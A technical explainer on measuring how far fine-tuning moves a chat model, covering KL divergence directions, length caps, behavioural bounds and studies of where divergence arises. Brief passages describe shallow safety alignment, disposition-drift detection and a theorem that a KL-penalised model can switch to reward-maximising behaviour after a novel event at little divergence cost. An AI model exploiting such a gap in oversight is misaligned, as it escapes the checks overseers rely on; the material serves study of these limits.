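# Measuring how far fine-tuning moves a chat model: full-sequence KL divergence and behavioural metrics

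## What drift is and what can be measured

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further, usually on a modest set of examples chosen for one purpose, such as reviewing contracts or writing in a company's house style. This changes the weights that the model uses for every answer, so fine-tuning for contract review can also change how the model explains a recipe, how long its answers are, or which questions it declines. Drift is any difference between the model before and after fine-tuning, intended or not, in the probabilities it assigns to words or in its observable behaviour.

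Researchers measure drift mainly in two ways. They compare the probabilities of the original and fine-tuned models, most often with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or they give both models the same prompts and count how often the answers, the format or some other behaviour changes.

### From next-token probabilities to whole responses

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the response so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. Sampling software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws an end token, which closes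 the response.

The software can also divide the logits by a number, the temperature, before the softmax. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that log-probabilities by definition refer to temperature 1. A divergence computed from them therefore describes sampling at that setting. Running both models at 0.2 gives sharper distributions, and the amount of drift may be different.

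Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a complete response. If a model assigns 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 to three successive tokens and then 0.7 to the end token, the probability of that response is 0.252. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) treats a language model as a distribution over all finite strings. The end token belongs in the product because two models that agree on every word but stop at different points are different distributions. A length cap, which ends the measurement after a fixed number of tokens, changes the quantity being measured.

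### What fine-tuning does, and why the base model is the reference

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses a fixed set of prompts, each paired with a response that a person or another model wrote. At each position in the response, training raises the probability of the token that comes next. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses and a scorer grades them. The scorer might be a program that checks a sum or a second network trained on human preferences. Training then makes the well-graded responses more probable and the badly graded ones less so. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes SFT as a per-token update and RL from human feedback as tuning at the level of the response.

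Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two objectives side by side. Both involve log π(y|x), the log-probability that the model in training, π, assigns to response y given prompt x:

SFT loss = −average of log π(y|x), with y from the fixed dataset

RL loss = −average of A(x,y) · log π(y|x), with y sampled from the model itself

The advantage, A(x,y), is the reward of response y relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt x. SFT trains on the text in its dataset, so it can pull a model towards text the model would almost never have produced. RL trains only on the model's own samples, though over many steps these can also move far from what the original model would have produced.

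The sensible reference for measuring drift is the chat model as it was just before the fine-tune. This report calls that model the base model, written q, and the fine-tuned model p. Elsewhere, "base model" often means a raw pretrained network, which behaves quite differently. Lambert gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of web text, while Tülu 3 405B, a model with chat training, answers in two sentences. If the reference were a pretrained model, all of that chat training would count as drift. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes seven models that already follow instructions and reports every change relative to the starting model, because most organisations adapt someone else's chat model in this way.

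Many RL recipes already compute the KL divergence between the model and a reference during training, and subtract it from the reward to limit how far the model moves. The logged value doesn't always measure total drift, because it depends on the reference. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists an older copy of the model in training, an SFT model and "another prior" as possible references. If the reference changes during the run, the logged KL can stay small even if the model has changed a lot since the start.

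### KL divergence and its two directions

KL divergence is the average log-ratio of two models' probabilities over text drawn from one of them. For responses y to a given prompt,

KL(p||q) = sum over all y of p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

Natural logarithms give the result in nats. A log-ratio of 1 nat means that one model assigns the text e ≈ 2.72 times the probability that the other does. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Researchers can't compute the full sum because the set of possible responses is infinite, so they estimate the divergence from sampled responses and average over a set of prompts.

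A vocabulary of two tokens shows the arithmetic. Suppose every response is a single word, and the base model answers Yes with probability 0.9 and No with probability 0.1. After the fine-tune both have probability 0.5. Half of the fine-tuned model's responses are Yes, with log-ratio ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.588, and half are No, with log-ratio ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.609. The average is 0.511 nats. Now draw the responses from the base model and turn the ratio over: 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 nats. These are the same two models, and the numbers differ because the averages run over different text. (Total variation, half the summed absolute difference between two distributions and the largest possible difference in the probability of any event, is 0.4 here whichever model comes first.)

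The gap between the two divergences can be much larger. If the base model answers Yes and No equally often and the fine-tuned model answers No only once in a thousand times, the divergence is 0.69 nats on the fine-tuned model's outputs and 2.76 on the base model's. If the fine-tuned model never answers No, the divergence on its outputs is still only ln 2, about 0.693, while the divergence on base outputs is infinite. Swapping the two models reverses the pattern. KL on base outputs is therefore very sensitive to things the fine-tuned model has stopped doing, which makes it useful for detecting lost abilities. KL on fine-tuned outputs is more useful for detecting new bad habits, because it is very sensitive to things the fine-tuned model has started doing that the base model hardly ever did.

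Most papers call the two directions "forward" and "reverse", but they apply the words to different pairs of distributions. Shenfeld and colleagues use "forward" for KL(q||p), with the base model first, and "reverse" for KL(p||q). Lambert also uses "reverse" for the KL to the reference policy, but later in the same chapter he defines both words relative to a target distribution, which is the training data for SFT or the reward-optimal model for RL, not the base model. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) uses both words in one equation, "forward" for the data against the model and "reverse" for the model against its reference. In *CPGD* (2025), the forward KL compares the model from the previous training step with the current one. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) bases the names on which distribution stays fixed during optimisation, and it writes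 p for the fixed reference and q for the model in training, the opposite of the lettering used above.

Forward KL generally puts the fixed distribution first, but which distribution is fixed changes from paper to paper. Prose descriptions can also mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues refer to the divergence "between the fine-tuned and base policy", but their formula puts the base model first. Naming the model that supplies the text is safer. KL on fine-tuned outputs is KL(p||q), and KL on base outputs is KL(q||p). *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), a paper on training a student model to imitate a teacher, gives the reason in passing: the reverse KL "hides an expectation over student-generated sequences".

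### Teacher forcing and free generation

Two models' next-token distributions are comparable only if both models are given the same text. Teacher forcing ensures this by feeding the same finished response to both models. The experimenter then records the probabilities each model assigns to the next token at every position, regardless of what that model would have generated itself. In free generation, each model produces its own response and every token it samples becomes part of its input, so the two models' inputs can differ.

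The two procedures can give quite different results. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the base model replies with just the name while the fine-tuned model replies in a full sentence. Teacher forcing on the base model's reply shows a large difference at the first token, although the answers agree. Conversely, suppose an early token has probability 0.51 under one model and 0.49 under the other, and a single rival token takes up the rest. The KL at that position is less than a thousandth of a nat, but if each model always generates its most probable token, the two responses will differ from that point and may end in different answers.

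*Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) uses both procedures, though the models it compares are not a base and its fine-tune. Two larger models score the same responses from a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The token mismatch ratio is 0.218 for the larger model from the same family and 0.246 for the one from another family. The paper compares response lengths using independent generation, which is necessary because under teacher forcing the supplied text fixes the length.

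The experimenter must also decide which model's text to teacher-force. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separate this choice from the direction of the KL at each position, although the two are usually made together. All four combinations can be computed, but by the chain rule of probability, only the two in which the model that comes first in the KL also wrote the text add up to a KL between whole responses. Averaging the per-token KL(p||q) over the base model's responses gives a usable number, but it does not equal the whole-response KL in either direction.

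### What each level of access permits

Which of these measurements are possible depends on what the experimenter can get out of the two models.

| Access to both models | What it yields | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | The complete next-token distribution at every position | Exact per-token KL and total variation; counts of token flips; everything in the rows below |
| Probabilities of sampled tokens | Each model's probability for the tokens that occur in a given text | Sampled estimates of full-sequence KL; everything in the row below |
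| Text only | Responses | Answer agreement, correctness flips, format adherence, response length, refusals |

A token flip is a position where the two models' most probable tokens differ. Answer agreement is the share of prompts on which both models give the same final answer. A correctness flip is a test item that only one of the models gets right. Format adherence is the share of responses that meet a checkable requirement, such as being valid JSON.

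Anyone with the weights of both models can compute full probabilities, but commercial interfaces offer less. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log-probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. Even these carry much more information than text alone. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token back and compare the average log-probabilities over repeated requests. This method can detect a single step of fine-tuning in some of the models they altered. Across all their alterations it scored 0.915 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, compared with 0.670 for a test on 50-token responses to 25 prompts. Every method had difficulty detecting fine-tuning with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added weights. A detector of this kind can show that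 a model changed, but it doesn't measure how far the model's responses moved.

Experimenters often have more access to one model than the other. Suppose the base model is open and the fine-tuned model is available only through an interface that returns log-probabilities for its own output. The experimenter can sample from the fine-tuned model, score the same text with the base model and estimate KL on fine-tuned outputs. Estimating KL on base outputs would require the interface to score text it did not generate, which many interfaces do not support. If the interface returns only text, the fine-tuned model's term in every log-ratio is missing. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) works under this restriction and tests only whether the two models' output distributions differ on any prompt. *You've Changed* (2025) also needs no probabilities, because it compares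 the distributions of chosen features in two bodies of generated text.

Repeated sampling can in principle recover the missing probabilities. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proposes this for closed models, drawing the next token many times from the same context and counting how often each token appears. This works poorly for KL because a token with probability 0.0001 will most likely not appear in a thousand draws. Its estimated probability is then zero, and its log-ratio has no finite value. The sampling must also be repeated at every position.

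### Distance and capability

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra et al., 2024) distinguishes capability metrics from distance metrics, and every metric above falls into one of these two groups. Capability metrics measure how good a model is. They include test accuracy and perplexity, which reflects how probable a model finds some reference text. Distance metrics, such as KL divergence and correctness flips, measure how much a model differs from a particular other model. Capability scores are averages, so opposite changes cancel out. A model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others has the same accuracy as before. Similarly, lower probabilities on some tokens can offset higher ones elsewhere when perplexity is calculated.

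Their evidence comes from compressed models, which save memory by storing the weights less precisely or removing parts of the network. A compressed model is supposed to copy the original, so any distance between them is a flaw. But fine-tuning is meant to change a model, so a distance of zero would mean that it had done nothing.

We therefore cannot tell from a drift number whether a change was wanted. Thede and colleagues report that after a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters was trained on legal data, it scored 0.4% higher on a knowledge test and 0.7% higher on a test of following instructions, while its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4% and its verbosity score by 4.3%. A law firm might welcome the change in verbosity but would be unlikely to welcome the multilingual loss. A single KL figure would combine both changes with whatever the model had learned about law.

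A control fine-tune can help separate unwanted drift from the rest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) warns that readings from a model's internals respond to any kind of fine-tuning, and recommends comparing them with a matched fine-tune on harmless data. In its experiments on two small open models, training on correct advice did not make the models less aligned on a measure of self-interest, so the shift in the other fine-tunes came from the harmful content rather than from fine-tuning itself. KL needs the same comparison because it also rises with any fine-tune. It also helps to sort the prompts beforehand by whether the fine-tune was meant to change the responses. A fine-tune for contract work, for example, is meant to change answers about contracts but not about recipes.

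## What a length cap leaves out of the divergence

The KL divergence between two models' whole responses is the sum of contributions from every token position. Scoring only the first 20 or 64 tokens of each response saves computing time, but it drops the later contributions, which can be most or all of the total.

### Splitting the divergence by position

Let y_1, …, y_T be the tokens of a response, with the end token in last place, and let s_t stand for the prompt plus every token before position t. The response's probability is a product over positions, so its log-ratio is a sum:

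ln( p(y) / q(y) ) = sum over t = 1 … T of ln( p(y_t | s_t) / q(y_t | s_t) )

KL on fine-tuned outputs is the average of this sum over responses that the fine-tuned model writes. Now hold the text s_t fixed and look at one position. The fine-tuned model draws the next token from its own next-token distribution, so the log-ratio at that position averages out to the per-token KL, D_t. Adding the positions back together gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

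KL(p||q) = average, over responses from p, of D_1 + D_2 + … + D_T

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) states the rule in this form for responses of random length T. Because T varies, different responses contribute different numbers of terms. Amini and colleagues handle this by treating the end token as a state that a model cannot leave. Once it appears, both models repeat it forever with probability 1. The extra positions have a per-token KL of zero, so all responses can be treated as infinitely long without changing the total.

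The same steps work for KL on base outputs, except that the base model generates the text and is the first argument of each per-token KL. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) write out both versions for a teacher and a student model in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*.

Per-token KL is never negative, so stopping the sum after N positions gives a lower bound on the full divergence, and this bound can only rise or stay level as N grows. The capped sum is exactly the KL between the two models' distributions over the first N tokens. A capped sum of zero therefore means that the models agree on how responses begin, but they may still differ after the first N tokens.

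The lower bound holds for averages, but it can fail for the log-ratio of a single response. The running total falls at every token to which the base model assigned a higher probability than the fine-tuned model did. The bound can also fail when per-token KL(p||q) is averaged over the base model's text. Even a capped sum can then exceed the full KL(p||q), because the base model may often generate openings that the fine-tuned model almost never generates, and after which their next-token distributions differ sharply.

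### Three fine-tunes and a window

Suppose every response has 200 tokens, counting the end token, and the per-token KL is 0.05 nats for the first 20 positions and 0.01 nats for the other 180. The full divergence is 20 × 0.05 + 180 × 0.01 = 2.8 nats. A 20-token window captures 1.0 nat, or 36% of it, even though the per-token KL is five times as high inside the window as outside. Multiplying the window's average of 0.05 nats by 200 tokens overcorrects, giving 10 nats, more than three times the true value. To correct for the cap, we would need to know how the per-token KL changes along the response, which requires measuring the later positions.

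A fine-tuned model that has learned to add a disclaimer might match the base model exactly for the first 64 tokens. At position 65, the fine-tuned model starts a disclaimer with probability 0.9 and the base model with probability 0.1; otherwise, each ends the response. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9 = 1.76 nats, all of it at position 65, because both models continue the disclaimer in the same way once it has begun. An estimate capped at 64 tokens is exactly zero, however many responses the experimenter samples.

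A third pair of models differs only in when to stop. At every position the fine-tuned model ends the response with probability 0.02 and the base model with probability 0.01. If they continue, they choose among the other tokens in the same proportions. Each position that a response reaches contributes

0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) = 0.00391 nats.

The fine-tuned model's responses average 50 tokens, so the full divergence is 0.196 nats. A 20-token cap captures 33% of it, because on average 16.6 of those 50 tokens fall within the cap. On the base model's outputs, which average 100 tokens, the divergence is 0.312 nats, and the same cap captures 18% because a larger share of each response lies beyond it. This is the smallest drift of the three in nats, although a user would notice that responses had become half as long.

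In the stopping example, suppose a script adds up the log-ratios of the sampled tokens but skips the end token. Each remaining token was slightly less probable under the fine-tuned model, because that model was more likely to stop. The total therefore averages −0.50 nats, although a KL divergence can't be negative. Including the end token adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and brings the average to 0.196 nats.

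### Totals, means and response length

Per-token results also require a way to combine responses of different lengths. For example, one response might have 10 tokens and a total divergence of 1 nat, while another has 1,000 tokens and a total of 2 nats. Three ways of summarizing such results are common.

| Summary | Calculation | Result (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean total | (1 + 2) / 2 | 1.5 per response |
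| Pooled per-token mean | (1 + 2) / (10 + 1,000) | 0.003 per token |
| Mean of per-response means | (1/10 + 2/1,000) / 2 | 0.051 per token |

All three figures describe the same data, but the two that share a unit differ by a factor of 17. The pooled mean gives every token equal weight, so the long response dominates it. The mean of per-response means gives each response equal weight, and nearly all of its value comes from the short one.

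The same choice arises when reinforcement learning code combines training losses. Lambert gives an example with two sequences, one of five tokens and one of ten. In each, one token has a loss of 10 and the rest have a loss of 1. Averaging within each sequence and then across sequences gives 2.35, while averaging over all the tokens together gives 2.2. Some RL recipes use a third method, which divides each sequence's total loss by the maximum length, here ten, and then averages the results. This gives 1.65.

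Only the mean total estimates the full-sequence KL. The per-token means are popular partly because they behave better in training. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), a paper on training a student model against a teacher, notes that a summed KL penalty equals the response length times the mean penalty. A fixed penalty weight therefore penalises long responses more and can push the model towards short ones, so the paper uses the mean. This is a sensible reason to use the mean in training, but it doesn't apply to measurement, where a longer response gives two models more opportunities to differ.

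Differences in response length can still make comparisons misleading. If two fine-tuned models both drift by 0.01 nats per token, and one writes 100 tokens while the other writes 400, their totals are 1 nat and 4 nats, even though the second model has not moved further at any position. Reporting the mean total together with the mean response length addresses this, because dividing the total by the length gives the pooled per-token mean (1.5 / 505 = 0.003 in the table's example). The mean total can't be recovered in the same way from the mean of per-response means.

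### From nats to behaviour

The total divergence matters because it limits how much any behaviour can change. Some behaviours are either present or absent in a finished response, such as including a disclaimer, being valid JSON or ending in the correct answer. For a given prompt, let a be the probability of such a behaviour under the fine-tuned model and b its probability under the base model.

The proof starts by applying the chain rule again. Treat the yes/no label as if it came before the response. The full divergence then splits into the KL between the two models' labels and the average KL between responses with the same label. The second part is never negative, so

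KL(p||q) ≥ a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln( (1 − a)/(1 − b) )

This is an instance of the data processing inequality, which states that summarising an outcome can never increase the divergence. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, applies it to whether a solution is correct. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and a fine-tune raises that to 90%, the divergence on that prompt must be at least 3.8 nats, however carefully the training is done. Moving any behaviour from 10% to 90% requires at least 1.76 nats, and the divergence in the disclaimer example equals this minimum because the fine-tune changed nothing else.

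We can turn the inequality into a limit on the change a − b. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, sets out the argument. The right-hand side equals the integral of (a − u)/(u(1 − u)) as u runs from b to a. Since u(1 − u) is never more than 1/4, the integral is at least 2(a − b)². Rearranging gives Pinsker's inequality:

|a − b| ≤ √( KL(p||q) / 2 )

Above 2 nats the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the inequality no longer excludes anything. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality covers larger divergences. Its proof uses the total variation V, the largest possible value of |a − b|. Adding up the smaller of p(y) and q(y) over all responses gives 1 − V, and adding up the larger gives 1 + V. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these sums, 1 − V², is at least the square of the sum of √(p(y)q(y)). That last sum is the average of √(q(y)/p(y)) over the fine-tuned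 model's responses, and Jensen's inequality puts it at e^(−KL/2) or more. So 1 − V² ≥ e^(−KL), and

|a − b| ≤ √( 1 − e^(−KL(p||q)) )

Pinsker's inequality gives the tighter limit up to 1.594 nats and Bretagnolle–Huber the tighter one beyond that, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018).

| Full-sequence KL (nats) | Largest change, Pinsker | Largest change, Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
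| 0.196 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 2.8 | no limit | 0.97 |
| 6.76 | no limit | 0.999 |

At 0.196 nats, the value from the stopping example, the limit is fairly close to the largest actual change, which is in the chance that a response ends within 69 tokens. That chance rises from 0.50 to 0.75. At 2.8 nats the limit is 0.97, which rules out very little, but no limit based on KL alone could be much lower. *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound* (Koolen, 2020) derives the best possible limit for any given KL, which has no simple formula and has to be computed numerically. At 2.8 nats it is about 0.94. A fine-tuned model reaches it by always doing something the base model does 6% of the time.

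The last row of the table comes from a real fine-tune, in which Amini and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews. They estimated its divergence from the starting model at 6.76 nats, averaged over 512 prompts. At that level the inequalities permit almost any change. Even at a steady 0.01 nats per token, Pinsker's limit grows with the square root of the response length and reaches 1 at 200 tokens.

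A large divergence does not prove that any particular behaviour has changed, because the models may differ only in wording. The inequalities are most useful when the full-sequence KL is small, because they then tightly limit the change in every behaviour, including those nobody thought to test. They also hold for averages over prompts. Both limits are concave functions of the KL, so the average change is no larger than the limit computed from the average KL.

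If we know how often the base model shows a behaviour, the data processing inequality gives a tighter limit than either general one. Suppose the base model does something harmful once in a million responses. At 0.1 nats, Pinsker's inequality would allow an increase of 22 percentage points, but solving the first inequality for a gives a ceiling of about 1.2%. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) presents this as an advantage of penalising KL on fine-tuned outputs during training, because outcomes that are very unlikely under the base model must stay unlikely. The protection weakens quickly as the divergence grows, and at 2.8 nats the ceiling is 24%.

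Some properties only show up across a set of responses. For example, a fine-tuned model might give nearly the same answer every time, even though each answer is fine on its own. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure this by the probability that two independent responses to a prompt are identical, or by their expected similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that neither measure can differ between two models by more than √KL. The divergence for a pair of independent responses is 2 × KL, so Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of √(2 × KL / 2) = √KL. In their experiments on synthetic languages, where they could calculate exact probabilities, the bound held in every context they evaluated.

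### Behaviour after the window

A KL capped at N tokens supports the same inequalities, but only for behaviours determined by those tokens. In the first example, the 1.0 nat measured over 20 tokens implies that the probability of opening with an apology changed by at most 0.71. It gives no bound for whether the response ends with a correct sum, stays under a word limit or closes its last JSON bracket. These depend on later tokens, so their probabilities can move from 0 to 1 while the capped KL stays at zero. In the disclaimer example, a 64-token KL would be zero even though the behaviour went from 10% of responses to 90%.

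A short window can also miss a lasting change. A single decision can shape everything that follows, as it did with the disclaimer, and all the KL it adds may fall at the point where the model makes it. Cohen and colleagues prove a result of this kind for an idealised base model that predicts a trusted person's actions by weighing every possible computer program. After an event that has never happened before, a second model can switch to pursuing nearly the maximum reward for the rest of its run. The total KL has a ceiling that depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the goal, and this ceiling doesn't rise with each later action. The base model gives such a switch some probability in a new situation, and once the switch has begun, it comes to predict more of the same.

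Real chat models are not ideal predictors, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how many nats a given change will add to the divergence. But it does undermine the assumption that a lasting change in behaviour must add to the divergence throughout the response.

### What "uncapped" can mean

Sampling software always has a maximum response length, at which it stops whether or not the model has produced an end token. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) aim to control the KL between whole responses, and in their main experiments they train on responses of at most 1,024 tokens. Zhao and colleagues allow up to 8,192 tokens when they evaluate their models. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a paper on what reinforcement learning changes in a model's next-token distributions, includes the maximum length in the chain rule by ending the sum at a fixed last position.

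"Uncapped" can therefore reasonably mean that the experimenter scored every token the model generated, with no shorter cut-off for the measurement. Whether the result is the full-sequence KL depends on the length limit of the deployed system. A measurement that stops at 1,024 tokens covers complete responses if the deployed system also stops there, but it is capped if the system allows 8,192.

The divergence missed by a generation limit equals the probability that a response reaches the limit unfinished, multiplied by the average divergence remaining in those responses. In the stopping example, a limit of 200 tokens cuts off 1.8% of the fine-tuned model's responses and misses 1.8% of the divergence. The loss can be large even when few responses are cut off. If 1% of responses reach the limit and would have run for another 10,000 tokens at 0.01 nats per token, the measurement misses 1 nat.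 Fine-tuning can produce such responses. When Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, minimising KL(small ‖ large) often pushed the small model's responses towards the 8,192-token limit.

Unfinished responses should stay in the average, scored up to the last token the model produced. In the stopping example with a limit of 20 tokens, this gives the correct capped value of 0.065 nats, a lower bound on the full divergence of 0.196. Discarding the unfinished responses raises the average log-ratio to 0.60 nats, because it keeps only the responses in which the fine-tuned model stopped early, where it differs most from the base model. Appending an end token to each unfinished response, as if the model had chosen to stop there, gives 0.53 nats. Both figures exceed the full divergence, so neither is a valid lower bound.

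A report of an uncapped measurement should state the generation limit in tokens and, for each model, the share of responses that reached it without an end token. A difference in that share between the two models is itself a form of drift. If more than a few responses reach the limit, the experimenter can continue them under a higher limit and see whether the total rises. If it keeps rising, the report should give the result as a lower bound in nats. "Uncapped" refers only to length, so the report should also state any value cap, which limits how much a single token can contribute.

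## Where in a response the models differ

Studies have found many changes that appear late in a response or at places that vary between responses, especially after training for reasoning. Two earlier comparisons of chat models with their pretrained base models, in 2023 and 2024, made it seem plausible that the models differed mainly in their first few tokens, in which case measuring only a short window at the start would lose little.

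### Early differences between chat and pretrained models

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had a chat model answer 1,000 user requests, always choosing its most probable token. They then teacher-forced each response through the pretrained model and recorded how it ranked each token the chat model had chosen. The pretrained Llama-2-7b ranked 77.7% of the chat version's tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. In all three pairs of models they compared, fewer than 8% of tokens ranked fourth or lower. Most of these were stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or words used in refusals. The average KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions fell as the response went on.

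*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) measured KL(chat‖pretrained) on fixed text, using 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers from a third model. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. This is partly because much of the effect of safety training was to change how responses open. Llama-2-7B-Chat begins 96.1% of its responses to the same requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a pretrained model usually continues such an opening as a refusal. Starting the pretrained Llama's responses with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1%.

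Neither curve is an exact breakdown of a full-sequence KL. Lin and colleagues used the chat model's own text, but they always took the most probable token instead of sampling. The other experiment used harmful answers that the chat model would almost never produce, so it shows how the model would continue after an unlikely start. Both studies also use a pretrained model as the reference. A chat model already opens replies like an assistant, so fine-tuning one may produce a smaller early peak.

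In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-2 with its chat version on 100 samples and also found the largest divergence in roughly the first 10 tokens. They then trained only the pretrained model's output layer, which turns its internal state into logits, to imitate the chat model. This removed nearly all the divergence at the first positions but less of it at later positions. On grade-school mathematics problems, the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.7%, the adjusted model 14.0% and the chat model 23.0%.

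One of those problems ends with the sum 204 + 160 + 330. The chat model gave the correct total, 694, and the adjusted model gave 894. When the researchers fed the chat model's solution to the original pretrained model, the token it rated most probable for the hundreds digit was also 8. That digit comes near the end of the response, so a window covering only the first 20 tokens would have missed the change.

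### Scattered changes after reinforcement learning

*Sparse but Critical* examines reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's final answers. It compares Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model, with two versions trained on mathematics, one using SimpleRL and the other DAPO. SimpleRL restricts each training update more tightly than DAPO, which has no KL penalty and lets an update raise a token's probability further. Each trained model wrote 32 responses to every problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and the researchers compared the models' next-token distributions along that text.

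They used the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence instead of KL. If M is the equal mixture of the two distributions,

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p||M) + ½ KL(q||M)

JS divergence is the same whichever model comes first and never exceeds ln 2, or 0.693 nats. In the earlier example, where the probability of Yes falls from 0.9 to 0.5, it is 0.102 nats, while the two KL divergences are 0.511 and 0.368 nats.

The JS divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average it was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose a little towards the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses did not follow this average closely, with high values appearing sporadically throughout. The study measures position as a fraction of response length, so a 20-token window might miss the early peak. In a 3,000-token response,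 for example, the first 5% is 150 tokens.

The shares of positions with near-zero divergence partly reflect how the researchers computed it. Before comparing two distributions, they kept only the most probable tokens that together reach 70% of the probability. If one model gives a token probability 0.95 and the other gives it 0.72, only that token remains in both distributions, and the JS divergence is exactly zero. Without truncation, if one other token had all the remaining probability, the KL divergence at that position would be 0.18 nats. The researchers repeated the comparison with estimates of the full distributions and again found near-zero divergence at most positions, so truncation does not explain the whole pattern.

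These figures also can't be converted into a full-sequence KL. JS divergence is capped at 0.693 nats at each position, and ordinary JS divergences at successive positions do not add up to the JS divergence between whole responses. Values "near zero" at most positions also don't guarantee a small total over a long response.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seems to spread its changes more widely. When the same team trained Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, many more positions had high divergence, and average divergence rose throughout the response. The training text may account for part of this difference. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, partly controlled for this by training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions with both SFT and RL, though a larger model wrote the SFT responses.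 SFT again produced the higher KL, on both reasoning and non-reasoning tasks, and changed token rankings at many positions throughout the response. The RL version's changes more often involved connecting words such as "But" and "So". *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the ranking method of Lin and colleagues to another pair of fine-tunes and also found broader shifts after SFT than after GRPO, a common RL algorithm.

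But RL sometimes changes a model's predictions at many positions. *Rebellious Student* (2026) measured JS divergence on responses to 30 mathematics problems that the starting model rarely solved. A GRPO-trained model stayed close to the starting model at most positions. With RLRT, an RL method designed to encourage exploration, the divergence exceeded 0.1 nats at far more positions. At those positions, only about half of the RLRT model's 20 most probable tokens were also in the starting model's top 20. We therefore can't tell from the name of a training method how widely it has changed a model.

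### Swapping tokens between the models

Two models may diverge at positions where the choice of token doesn't matter. *Sparse but Critical* tests whether it does by having the models write a response together. The pretrained model generates the text, but wherever the JS divergence exceeds a threshold, the RL-trained model supplies the next token and the pretrained model continues from there. The reverse experiment swaps the two models' roles. The thresholds for Qwen2.5-32B ranged from 0.03 to 0.1 nats.

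| Test and RL recipe | RL tokens inserted per response | Accuracy of pretrained model, before and after | Pretrained tokens inserted per response | Accuracy of RL model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% → over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% → under 4% |
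| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5% → over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% → under 4.5% |

The counts leave out swaps where both models produced the same token. In the SimpleRL run on AIME 2024, changing about 38 tokens in a response of roughly 1,000 was enough to raise the pretrained model's accuracy to the trained model's.

Swapping every divergent token predictably recovers the accuracy, because the combined system then differs from the RL model only where the two nearly agree. How few tokens this takes and what happens when the swapping stops early are more informative. The researchers limited the number of swaps and let the original model finish each response alone. The first few swaps changed accuracy measurably in both directions, so early tokens matter, but accuracy kept changing gradually as the researchers allowed more swaps. Accuracy would have levelled off after the first few swaps if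 the opening had settled the outcome.

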